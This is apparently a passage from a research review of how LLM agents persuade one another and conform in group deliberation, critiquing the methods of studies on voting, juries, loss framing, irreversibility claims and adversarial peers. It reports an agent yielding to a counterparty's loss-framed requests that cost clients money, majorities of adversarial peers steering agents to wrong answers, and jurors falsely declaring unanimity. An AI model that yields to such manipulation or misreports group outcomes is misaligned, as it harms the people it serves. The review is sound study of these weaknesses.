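The reported strategies are patterns of voting rather than of argument. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2, the "collaborative builders", often voted for models that had voted for them and changed alliances. The "competitive soloists" (both Gemma models and Llama 3) supposedly voted for themselves often and won little, though Gemma 3 voted for itself in only 3% of mixed rounds. The other five models kept more cautiously to minority positions.

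Agents in the mixed groups appear less loyal than those in the uniform groups, but the mixed groups were twice as large. The table also shows the rates expected from random voting, where each vote received in the previous round counts as one chance to return it.

| | Ten different models | If random | Five copies of one model | If random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for a different agent than in the last round | 72% | 90% | 43% | 80% |
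| Returned a vote from the last round | 16% | 10% | 45% | 20% |

In both settings, agents voted for the same colleague's proposals more often than chance would predict, and this tendency was stronger among copies. That could reflect an alliance, or one colleague may have kept writing better rules. Switches are also hard to interpret, because every round brought new proposals and an agent could change its vote without changing its mind.

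Two of the other measures are of little use. Hota and Jokinen take the denser voting network in uniform groups (0.25 compared with 0.11) as a sign of closer mutual support. But when each of $n$ agents casts one vote, the density depends only on group size. It is $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten. They also report how often an agent's vote explanation kept the theme of its proposal and how often the theme changed. These should add up to 100%, but for DeepSeek-R1 in mixed groups they are 30% and 90%.

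### Values that accompany a changed verdict

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, came closer to linking arguments with stance changes. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. Two models each gave a verdict and an explanation at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's message and answered again, for up to four rounds. The models were instructed to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change theirs merely to agree.

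The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The percentages below are shares of all 1,000 posts.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| Gemini and GPT | 46.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT 0.6% |

Discussion ended as soon as the models agreed, so every change of verdict came from a disagreement. In disagreements with GPT, Claude abandoned its first verdict about 83% of the time and Gemini about 89%. There was no control in which a model reconsidered its verdict alone, so Claude and Gemini may have made some of these changes even without the discussion.

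Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tagged each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT appealed more to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to constructive dialogue and settling conflicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen called a value "inherited" if a model had not cited it in the first round but an opponent had, and the model then cited it after changing its verdict. Claude and Gemini often inherited values of personal liberty from GPT, while GPT most often inherited empathy and understanding from Claude.

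Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat inherited values as a stand-in for the most convincing ones. That inference is shaky because GPT hardly ever changed its verdict. The other model made almost every change in GPT's debates, so whatever values GPT favoured would have had the most chances to be inherited, convincing or not. An agent may also cite new values because its verdict has changed, whatever caused the change. For example, an agent that now thinks the author did nothing wrong will naturally mention the author's right to set boundaries. Models also cited more similar values once they agreed. Similarity rose by 30 to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by 6 to 17% in those that never reached it, but agreeing on the verdict could produce similar explanations as easily as the reverse.

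Speaking order had a clearer effect. When GPT and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66.1% of the posts. When Claude went first and GPT could read its verdict before answering, they agreed on nearly 90%. When GPT went first, they agreed on only about 40%, so reading GPT's verdict may even have made Claude more likely to disagree with it.

A statistical model of all the debates separates the tendency to follow other agents from the tendency to repeat one's own verdict. Each matching verdict that GPT had already seen in the current round multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by 8.68, compared with 5.21 for Gemini and only 1.05 for Claude. But having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied GPT's odds of repeating it by 8.27, also the highest of the three. GPT was easily influenced before it had answered but tended to keep its verdict afterwards,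 so an experimenter who tried only one debate format would have concluded either that it conforms or that it is stubborn.

### Credibility, emotion and logic

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), speaking order had no detectable effect on how often agents agreed or how confident they became. This may be because each agent had already rated the dilemma alone before hearing any arguments.

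Liu and colleagues studied how an agent's persona, the character it is prompted to play, affects its arguments. They sampled 500 personas that varied in age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. When two agents disagreed about who was to blame in a dilemma, they debated for up to five rounds and gave a new rating after every turn. A language model scored each message for ethos (credibility or authority), pathos (emotion) and logos (logic), Aristotle's three modes of persuasion.

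Logic scored highest for every political and personality group, and personas mostly changed the mix of emotion and authority. Characters who were left-libertarian, open or agreeable appealed more to emotion. Authoritarian characters, particularly on the right, and conscientious ones relied more on authority. The four models gave broadly similar results, except for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Authoritarian characters reached agreement less often and more slowly. The persona changed both how an agent argued and how willing it was to give way, and the debates cannot separate the two effects, so this result does not establish that appeals to authority work badly. Open and agreeable characters used more emotion and reached agreement more often, but closed and disagreeable characters more often saw a debate end on their own first answer. Some of the agents that wrote the emotional appeals therefore probably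 yielded.

Scores for all three modes fell as the debates went on, with emotion falling most and logic least. Liu and colleagues describe the later arguments as more tempered, but the scores could also fall without any change of style, because an agent that has come to agree has less to argue about. By the end, the models gave a higher probability to their chosen rating whether or not they had changed it, so growing confidence is not evidence that an argument has persuaded an agent.

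### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues studied how opinions change when no fact can settle the question. They used the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle with no accepted answer about whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. They gave 140 agents opinions about a statement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). A program repeatedly picked two agents at random. One defended its opinion, and the other accepted or rejected the argument and could change its own opinion by one point.

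Half of the simulations used the statement that the ship was still the same, and the other half used the statement that it was completely different. Starting from evenly spread opinions, agents running on Mistral-7B came to agree with whichever statement they were given. These two conclusions contradict each other, so the merits of the arguments can hardly explain both. Agents running on Llama-3-8B agreed that the ship was the same and ended up mildly disagreeing that it was different, which looks more like a consistent view.

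Mistral agents accepted an argument more than 60% of the time when the speaker agreed with the statement under discussion more than they did, but as little as 20% of the time when the speaker agreed less. Cau and colleagues conclude that the agents are selective rather than sycophantic.

To support this, they ran a toy version in which every agent always accepts, and most agents ended up strongly disagreeing. When every agent always rejected, most ended up strongly agreeing, somewhat as in the real simulations. If these runs began with evenly spread opinions, both results are odd, because agents that always step toward a random partner should gather in the middle, and agents that always step away should split between the two ends. The rule for updating opinions may favour one end of the scale. If so, part of the drift toward agreement comes from the rule and not from the models.

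Cau and colleagues also ran each speaker's argument through a small classifier trained to recognise logical fallacies. It flagged about a fifth of the arguments, mostly for irrelevance, doubtful appeals to credibility or faulty logic. When starting opinions were evenly spread, listeners changed their opinion after 65 to 71% of the flagged arguments in the Llama runs and 54 to 55% in the Mistral runs. The published version of the study, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), concludes that fallacies play "a measurable role in driving opinion change".

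These percentages do not support that conclusion, because there are no matching figures for arguments without a fallacy. If listeners changed their opinion just as often after those arguments, the fallacies made no difference. The count also includes changes in either direction, so a listener that moved away from the position a fallacious argument supported counts as influenced by it. Agents that chose at random between moving up, moving down and staying put would change their opinion about 62% of the time on this scale.

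### What labels from another model can establish

A language model can label thousands of messages using the same instructions, which few research teams could do by hand. If its labels match those of human coders, as they mostly did for NomicLaw's vote explanations, they are decent evidence of how often agents make a given kind of argument and whether this varies by model or topic. The labels are less reliable for subtle distinctions. A coder that must choose one dominant theme will miss a brief warning at the end of a long argument about fairness, even if the other agents were responding to the warning.

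Model coders that agree with humans on average can still make errors that lean one way. Llama 3 and Gemma 3 labelled arguments from a game they had played, and they may have found texts by similar models easier to classify. A coder that reads an explanation together with its verdict may also infer a value from the verdict, which would create a link between the two that the argument itself did not contain. Hiding the verdict from the coder and having humans check messages from each model separately would prevent or catch some of these errors.

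Even perfectly accurate labels would not show that an argument caused an agent to change its vote. The self-driving case led agents to talk about harm, and it could also have changed their votes independently of those arguments. When an agent rarely changes its own vote, the arguments it uses most will precede many changes by others, as GPT's did, whether or not they caused those changes. To find out how an appeal affects votes, an experimenter has to add or remove it and keep everything else the same.

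### Juries that never agree and groups that agree too much

Many messages that read as persuasive have little effect. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually convinces the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve agents, all running on either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout, played the jurors and voted after every twelve turns. A run ended when they were unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change.

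Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to reach a verdict. In GPT-4o juries, about one vote changed per run, whether or not the jurors were told to keep an open mind. In Llama juries, the same instruction raised the average from two changes to six. The number of evidence items a jury cited did not predict how many votes changed, but this comparison is weak because every jury cited at least six of the eight items.

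Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is rigid because OpenAI trained it more heavily on human ratings of its answers. The experiment can't test this because it compares two models that differ in many other ways. A simpler explanation is that the agents that refused to change their votes were playing the roles they were given. In two of the three conditions, the prompts assigned each juror's first vote and described one juror as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty". In the third, Ersoz removed the assigned votes but apparently kept the character descriptions.

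The transcripts could also mislead a reader about the outcome. Some agents, particularly those running on Llama, announced that the jury was unanimous when it was not, and a few wrote "THE END". The jurors' continuing disagreement showed up only in the separate votes.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found the opposite problem. He replayed 100 discussions in which small groups of people tried to solve the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards one must turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. In the main experiment the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in one in which the model reasons at length before answering.

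About a fifth of the human participants never posted, which makes a fair comparison with the agents difficult. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. When Shao replayed all 100 discussions with a different model, Qwen3-14B, 65.7% of the runs ended in full agreement, also a higher rate than the human groups reached however he counted their silent members. He then ran a control on DeepSeek in which the agents could not see one another's messages.

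| | Messages hidden | Messages visible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, all agreed | 31.0% | 87.0% |
| Chat mode, all agreed on a wrong answer | 4.7% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode, all agreed | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Reasoning mode, all agreed on a wrong answer | 0% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, the messages roughly doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, from 26.3% to 55.0%, but multiplied the share that agreed on a wrong one by nearly seven. In reasoning mode, most of the agreement occurred even without messages, because the agents solved a familiar puzzle in the same way. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. He did not test this version with the messages hidden, so the shared mistakes could come from the discussion or from the model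 itself.

The jury and replay findings can both be right, mainly because the tasks differed rather than the models. GPT-4o was rigid as a juror, but it changed its answer in nearly half of the cases when Hao and colleagues showed it other agents' answers to academic questions. An agent can work out the answer to an academic question or a logic puzzle again, and it can easily drop its starting answer. A juror's opinion was part of its character, and the case file did not settle who was right.

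Group size also affects how often agents reach unanimity. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of settling on the leading answer, a group of four, about the average in Shao's data, agrees completely 66% of the time, compared with 28% for a jury of twelve. Juries can therefore hang often even when individual agents are fairly easy to sway, though GPT-4o's jurors changed only one vote per run, which suggests that they were not easy to sway.

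A result from Shao fits this account. He used agents to replay a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer. The agents held their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had held theirs. The discussion involved only 20 students in five groups, and he ran the replay once.

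## Loss framing and claims that a choice cannot be undone

Loss framing describes a choice by what the group stands to lose rather than by the equivalent gain. It is fairly easy to test because an experimenter can write the same facts both ways. A claim that an action or a failure to act cannot be undone is harder to test because it adds information that, if true, can be an excellent reason for an agent to change its mind.

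### The disease problem and the value function

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example of loss framing in 1981. They asked participants to choose between two programs to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first program 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In the first group 72% chose the certain program, but in the second only 22% did. Researchers have replicated this effect many times, according to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026).

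Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, which they had introduced in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a value function turns each outcome $x$ into a subjective value:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ sets how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\alpha$ at 0.88 and $\lambda$ at 2.25.

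With $\alpha = 0.88$, saving 200 people for certain has a value of 105.9, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a value of 92.8, so the certain program looks better. In terms of deaths, the certain program comes to $-194.9\lambda$ and the gamble to $-185.6\lambda$, so the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

The parameter $\lambda$ multiplies both options in the second version, so it has no effect on the choice. The disease problem depends on the curve of the value function and does not measure loss aversion. Loss aversion matters when one option mixes gains with losses, like a proposal that will probably succeed but could fail. It makes people avoid the risk in that case, whereas the loss wording in the disease problem makes them take it. A prediction that agents will respond to loss framing therefore also has to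 say which choice the framing should favour. The effect of framing also depends on the kind of choice in research on health messages. *CogBias* (2026) cites work by Rothman and Salovey in which gain frames promoted prevention, while loss frames promoted detection.

Researchers also dispute the size of $\lambda$. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) lists three estimates from meta-analyses. Brown and colleagues estimated 1.96 from 150 studies, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown's data and found 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, which indicates almost no loss aversion.

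*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) recounts David Mandel's argument that the framing effect in the disease problem largely disappears once researchers account for how people read the numbers. A reader may, for example, take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. The two versions would then mean different things to that reader, who could sensibly prefer the certain program in only one of them. The paper suggests that language models may acquire such reading habits along with the language itself. If so, some apparent framing effects in agents may reflect ordinary interpretation of the wording.

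### When irreversibility is a good reason

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution. Suppose planners can build on a piece of wild land now or later, but can never restore it once they have built. If they build now, they can't use what they later learn about the land's value to decide whether to build. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value". Henry showed that planners who treat the average outcome as certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

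The argument does not depend on loss aversion, since it holds even for a planner who cares only about the average result. But it does require that waiting brings information that could change the decision, and that this information is worth more than what is lost by waiting.

Suppose a group of agents has to decide whether to ship a software patch. The patch has a 0.8 probability of being good, for a gain of 10, and a 0.2 probability of being bad, for a loss of 20. Waiting a day reduces the payoff by 1 but reveals whether the patch is good. The agents may also be able to roll back a bad patch before it does its damage, for a loss of 2.

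| Choice | Patch is good | Patch is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now, no rollback | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait a day, ship only if good | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Ship now, roll back if bad | 10 | −2 | 7.6 |

The agents should ship the patch if a rollback exists and wait if it doesn't. If a rollback exists but an agent falsely claims that nobody can undo the patch, a group that believes the claim will wait, and its expected result drops from 7.6 to 7. If no rollback exists but the group assumes that one does, it will ship, and correcting the mistake with a true claim raises the expected result from 4 to 7. In this example, ignoring a true warning lowers the expected result five times as much as believing a false one, so an agent that dismissed all such claims as scare tactics would do badly.

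A false claim can also work without convincing anyone. If the agents think the rollback works with probability $q$, shipping is worth $4 + 3.6q$ to them, which beats waiting only if $q$ is above 0.83. So a liar only has to raise their doubt that the rollback works above one in six. Waiting would also be the better choice if the rollback worked but reduced the payoff by more than 5.

If the extra day revealed nothing, waiting would be worth 3, less than the 4 from shipping immediately. The patch would still be irreversible, but that would no longer be a reason to wait.

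Loss aversion can lead to the same caution without these conditions. Suppose an agent counts each point lost as $\lambda$ points and each point gained as one. Shipping without a rollback then looks worth $8 - 4\lambda$. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of $\lambda = 2.25$, this is −1, so the agent would reject the patch even if waiting were impossible. The three later estimates give positive values of 0.16, 2.76 and 3.72. A message that emphasizes the possible loss of 20 could therefore stop a group from shipping a patch worth 4 on average, without giving the group any new information.

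Claims that a choice cannot be undone can also favour acting quickly. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the patch fixes, the company can't recover data they steal during the day of waiting. Once the loss from waiting exceeds 4, shipping is the better choice even without a rollback. The group then has to compare two irreversible outcomes, and a persuader may mention only one.

Unlike many appeals, an irreversibility claim is often easy to check, because the answer depends on the agents' tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what undoing them would take if new instructions arrived partway through a task:

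- Some actions, such as reading a log, change nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- Some have an exact inverse, which usually costs little.
- Some allow only compensation, at a cost that no algorithm can avoid once the agent has acted.
- Some allow no compensation at all.

Some consequences of a patch can be easier to undo than others. Restoring the old version may be simple, but customers whose orders were lost in the meantime can only get a refund. One agent could then call the patch reversible and another could call it irreversible, and both would be partly right. Asking what it would take to undo each consequence would settle more than arguing about the word "reversible". The people who build the system can also make a choice easier to reverse by adding ways to undo actions or by postponing the irreversible steps.

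### Two wordings of one vote

Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (March 2026) tested how much wording alone can change a model's choice. They gave each of 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of a vote between options A and B.

The first wording was about the reader's own survival and included the sentence "If you choose option A, you will survive". It added that a person who chose B would die if less than 50% of people chose B. The second was about everyone's survival. If more than 50% of people chose A, "those who chose Option B will die", and if more than 50% chose B, "everyone will survive". In both, the model had to say which option it would choose if it were a living person, and could answer with only one letter.

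Under either wording, A is safe whatever the others do, and B is dangerous only if most people choose A. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and in 68.8% with the second. Each model answered each version 20 times, for a total of 3,280 answers, about 8% of which were refusals or otherwise unusable. The effect varied between model families. Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek models went from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

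All of the framing came from the prompt. Each model answered in a new session and never saw another's answer, so no agent persuaded another. Wang and Zhang proposed that isolation makes framing effects stronger because isolated agents cannot correct one another, but they did not test this by including a condition in which agents talked.

It isn't a pure test of loss framing either, since both wordings mention survival and death. They differ in whose survival comes first. The first wording also makes it explicit that A is safe, while the hopeful phrase "everyone will survive" appears only in the second. The wordings aren't equivalent in an exact tie, where people who chose B survive under the first but their outcome is unspecified under the second, though this can hardly explain such a large difference.

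The wording may have changed how the models expected others to vote. Choosing B is safe if most people choose it, so a model that assumes everyone else is reading the same hopeful phrase has some reason to choose B too. The models would then have been responding to a hint about the result of the vote rather than weighing the same outcomes differently. Asking each model to predict the vote before choosing would help distinguish these two explanations.

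The effect was much smaller when the models reasoned at length before answering. With this "thinking" switched on, 25.4% of answers to the second wording were B, compared with 81.1% when it was off. For the first wording, the figures were 0.3% and 5.4%. This suggests that reasoning makes agents less sensitive to framing, but the comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of answers may come from models that differ in other ways.

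### Loss wording in advice and auctions

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) comes closer to testing loss framing itself. The researchers asked seven models for advice on high-stakes questions, stating the same probability as a gain, as a loss or neutrally. They collected 6,644 complete sets of three answers, one for each framing.

The advice fell into a different category (yes, no or uncertain) under loss wording than under gain wording in 32.41% of the sets, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. It went from uncertain to no in 1,301 sets and from yes to uncertain in 681, which together make up 92% of all the changes. Language models often answer differently on a second try, but chance alone can't explain this pattern, because it should produce roughly as many moves toward yes as toward no.

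The models also rated themselves as more confident under loss wording, though they had no additional information. In a group, this could give the more cautious agents undeserved influence. If a proposal needs everyone's approval, even a small change could decide the outcome, since one agent moving from yes to uncertain would block it.

Loss wording had a similar effect in auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, but the agents tended to bid less. In the loss version, the researchers gave each agent a starting sum, described every outcome as a loss from it, and told the agent to "Think carefully about what you might lose". This made the underbidding worse, with an average of −3.44, compared with −2.51 in the version that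 described outcomes as gains. The gain version had small effects that varied between models. Explaining how the payoffs worked helped agents more than any change of frame.

The loss prompt reworded the facts and also told agents to dwell on losses. This makes it a poor test of framing in the strict sense but a fairly realistic test of persuasion, since an agent stressing a loss will probably say something similar.

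In all three of these experiments, the framing came from the researcher's prompt, so any conclusion about messages between agents is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an agent receives its peers' messages as text in its prompt. But the effect could well be weaker in a discussion, because Batra and colleagues found that agents favour text labelled as their own over text from a peer, and because another agent may respond to a warning about losses by pointing out gains.

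### Loss framing in messages to an agent

The most direct evidence comes from *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026). In a long simulation, a counterparty called UBS repeatedly asked an agent to trade in a particular direction. Doing so could cost clients money by triggering their stop-loss orders, which execute automatically when the price reaches a set level. The framing was in UBS's messages, and the agent's own trading instructions were the same in every condition.

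The agent went along with 15 of 60 requests (25%) when UBS used loss framing and with 6 of 60 (10%) when it used gain framing. Clients lost a simulated \$1.77 million under loss framing and \$1.21 million under gain framing. The effect of loss framing did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for the market position the agent held at each request, and was 18.8 percentage points after the adjustment. The adjustment tests whether loss framing could have worked indirectly, by changing the agent's position early on and so making later requests more attractive.

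Most of the effect came early. At two requests in the first half of the simulated January, agents complied 75% and 80% of the time under loss framings, compared with 45% and 40% under gain framings. (These figures pool the study's several versions of each framing, so they aren't a breakdown of the totals above.) The advantage of loss framing then fell by about 6 points with each further request. Perhaps the agents began to treat a counterparty that kept warning of losses as less trustworthy, or perhaps the warnings became less effective with repetition. A test with a single message would have overstated the effect of loss framing over the whole simulation.

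The sample is small, with ten episodes of six requests each per condition, and what an agent does at one request probably affects what it does at the next. The researchers allowed for this dependence by resampling whole episodes, which gave slightly overlapping 95% intervals of 15 to 33% for loss framing and 2 to 18% for gain framing. The direction of the effect is fairly credible, but a repeat of the experiment could produce a much smaller difference.

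In the advice and auction experiments, loss wording made models more cautious. Here it made an agent more willing to do something harmful. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a persuader can attach the loss to either option. A persuader can argue against a trade by warning about what the agent could lose by making it, or argue for the trade by warning about what the agent could lose by refusing.

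It is also unclear how much this applies to groups. The agent dealt with one persistent counterparty that had its own interests, and it could not consult colleagues or vote. In a group deliberation, a loss-framed message would compete with other messages and might come from an agent that shares the receiver's goals.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven tactics in messages between agents, and found that framing helped persuaders on three models and hurt them on a fourth. The paper classes framing with emotional appeals, however, so it may not mean loss framing as discussed here. In Check Point's experiment, the agent became more obedient when teammates weighed the losses from blocked tickets against a brief look at a forbidden file, so an appeal to losses can also backfire.

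Researchers who sort agents' messages by type have mostly used categories too broad to single out loss framing or claims that a choice cannot be undone. Hota and Jokinen's "harm" category rests partly on the precautionary principle, the legal idea that serious possible harm justifies caution before the evidence is complete. This is close to an argument from irreversibility. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence. None of the six is specific to losses or permanence, though scarcity covers appeals such as "this is your last chance".

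In *Belief Cascades*, the persuaders first wrote a plan and then a message, and the plans contained more persuasive tactics than the messages did. An experimenter who instructs an agent to stress losses therefore needs to check that its messages do so. Otherwise, a weak result might only mean that the receivers never read the appeal.

### People in a collective-risk game

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) studied how AI arguments affect people who share a risk. Their 1,283 participants played in groups of about five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to give to a common pool. If the group gave at least six tokens per player, it prevented a fictional flood and everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose that round's tokens. In some groups, each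 player talked with an AI assistant before deciding how much to give.

Without an AI assistant, groups reached the target in an average of 3.75 of five rounds. Assistants that argued for cooperation raised this average to between 4.2 and 4.3, and assistants that argued for selfishness lowered it to between 2.0 and 2.5. The cooperative effect faded after the first few rounds, while the selfish effect lasted throughout the game. Players who received selfish advice also earned smaller bonuses than players without an assistant.

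Both assistants used loss framing, so it doesn't explain this difference. The cooperative assistant's instructions for players who mainly cared about their own earnings included "protect your own earnings from total loss", and the selfish assistant's included "every token contributed is money lost". The selfish assistant also suggested larger changes, typically a cut of two or three tokens, while the cooperative one typically suggested adding one. Groups without an assistant already succeeded most of the time, so the success rate had more room to fall than to rise. These two factors may account for part of the difference, so the game is weak evidence that selfish arguments are inherently more persuasive.

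### How an experiment could isolate irreversibility

None of these experiments varied whether participants could undo their choice or whether a message claimed they couldn't. Wang and Zhang's vote was about death, which is irreversible under both wordings. The trading study varied how the counterparty described losses, but not whether they were permanent. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of irreversibility claims on agents yet, so any estimate of how strongly such claims influence a group is a guess.

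The patch decision could serve as a test. A rollback would exist in half of the runs. In half of the runs with a rollback and half of those without, one agent would tell the others that nobody can undo the patch. It would help to raise the penalty for waiting from 1 to 2, which makes waiting worth 6, because under the original numbers shipping is better by only 0.6 when a rollback exists, and an agent could reasonably treat the options as equal. After the change, shipping would be better by 1.6 with a rollback, and waiting would be better by 2 without one.

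The researchers would also have to control what the agents can check. If the agents can read a reliable record of whether a rollback exists, a colleague's claim that the choice cannot be undone should not affect their decision. If a false claim does affect it, the agents are trusting the colleague over better evidence. Without such a record, the claim is itself evidence and a careful agent might well wait, so it would be a mistake to count every switch to waiting as a sign of manipulation.

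A belief probe could separate the information in the claim from its emotional force. After the message, each agent would estimate the probability that a rollback works and then choose. With waiting worth 6, shipping is better whenever that probability is above 0.56. If an agent estimates 0.9 and still waits, the claim has changed its choice through something other than its belief about the rollback. Repeating the test with flatter wording, such as "there is no rollback" instead of "there is no going back", would show whether the wording was responsible.

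To rule out general caution, the researchers could add runs in which the extra day reveals nothing. Waiting then has no option value, so an agent that understands why irreversibility matters should ship even without a rollback, while one that has only learned to be careful around words like "permanent" would probably wait anyway. Another version could present the damage from delay as permanent, to test whether agents respond to irreversibility itself or only when it favors doing nothing.

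## Credentials, reasons, emotion and length

Besides warning about losses, an agent can claim expertise, give reasons, appeal to emotion or write more. Experimenters measure the effect of each by keeping the question fixed and changing only how the peers argue.

Ko and colleagues published the broadest set of such tests in July 2026. One representative agent heard from five peers, then decided alone. The adversarial peers all argued for the same wrong option, while the others tried to answer the question. By default, every peer gave one sentence of reasoning.

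The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, MetaTool and BBQ. MetaTool's questions are about whether a request needs an external tool, and which one. BBQ tests for social bias with short stories about people from different groups. In the ambiguous version of a story, there isn't enough information to answer the question, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a fact that gives the answer.

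### The number and ability of opponents

With five honest peers, the representative's accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Most models also stayed accurate with one or two adversarial peers, but their accuracy dropped sharply once three of the five argued for the wrong answer. Qwen2.5 7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost accuracy from the first adversary onward. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five peers were adversarial. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, also dropped sharply with three adversaries, which ran on GPT-4o.

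On ambiguous BBQ questions, representatives resisted one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell quickly when there were more. On disambiguated questions, even one adversary lowered accuracy, but the decline was more gradual.

These results probably overstate how easily a majority overrides an agent's own judgment. Ko and colleagues told the representative to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain itself, so an agent that sides with three of five peers is partly following instructions. Each extra adversary added both a vote and an argument, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

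Ko and colleagues varied the peers' ability by running the adversaries on different models. The representative saw only numbered responses, so any effect had to come from the text. Three adversaries on Qwen2.5 14B did more damage to a representative on Qwen2.5 7B than three adversaries on the 7B model did. GPT-4o was also a more effective adversary than GPT-4o mini.

Ability was not the only factor, though. On several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. Gemma representatives were most vulnerable to adversaries running on Gemma 3 12B. A representative running on Qwen2.5 14B tended to do better when its same-model adversaries were switched to another model, even a more capable one. Agents may be more easily convinced by arguments that resemble what they would have written themselves. If so, a wrong argument could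 be unusually persuasive in a group whose agents all run on the same model.

### A confident falsehood against a plain answer

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied a simpler contest between two agents. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One agent explained the right answer neutrally, while the other defended a false one with confidence and emotion and never admitted doubt. A judge running on the same model then picked one answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

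The persuasion override rate (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also proposed a confidence-weighted version (CW-POR), which gives more weight to errors the judge is sure of:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if the judge picked the falsehood on question $i$ and 0 otherwise. The judge's confidence, $c_i$, is its rating divided by 5, times the higher of the two probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give $0.8 \times 0.92 = 0.736$.

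Suppose a judge decides four questions and gets one wrong, so the override rate is 25%. If its confidence is 0.736 on the wrong answer and 0.45 on each of the three right ones, the weighted rate is $0.736 / (0.736 + 1.35)$, or 35%. If it is 0.45 on the wrong answer and 0.736 on the right ones, the weighted rate is 17%. In general,

$$\text{CW-POR} = \text{POR} \times \frac{\text{average confidence when misled}}{\text{average confidence overall}}$$

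so the weighted rate exceeds the plain one only when the judge is surer of its errors than of its decisions in general. It also means that the weighted rate can change because the judge's confidence changed, even if it made just as many errors.

Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They found that judges sometimes chose a falsehood with high confidence. Their charts show the weighted rate by model, question type and length, but they give no overall percentage. Surprisingly, most of the models had a higher weighted rate on ordinary questions than on those designed to trip models up.

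It is also unclear how much the persuasive style contributed. A judge might have given the misconception as its answer before reading either agent, since TruthfulQA consists of questions that models tend to get wrong. Testing this would require having the judge answer alone, and then having it compare two answers written in the same plain style.

### Longer arguments

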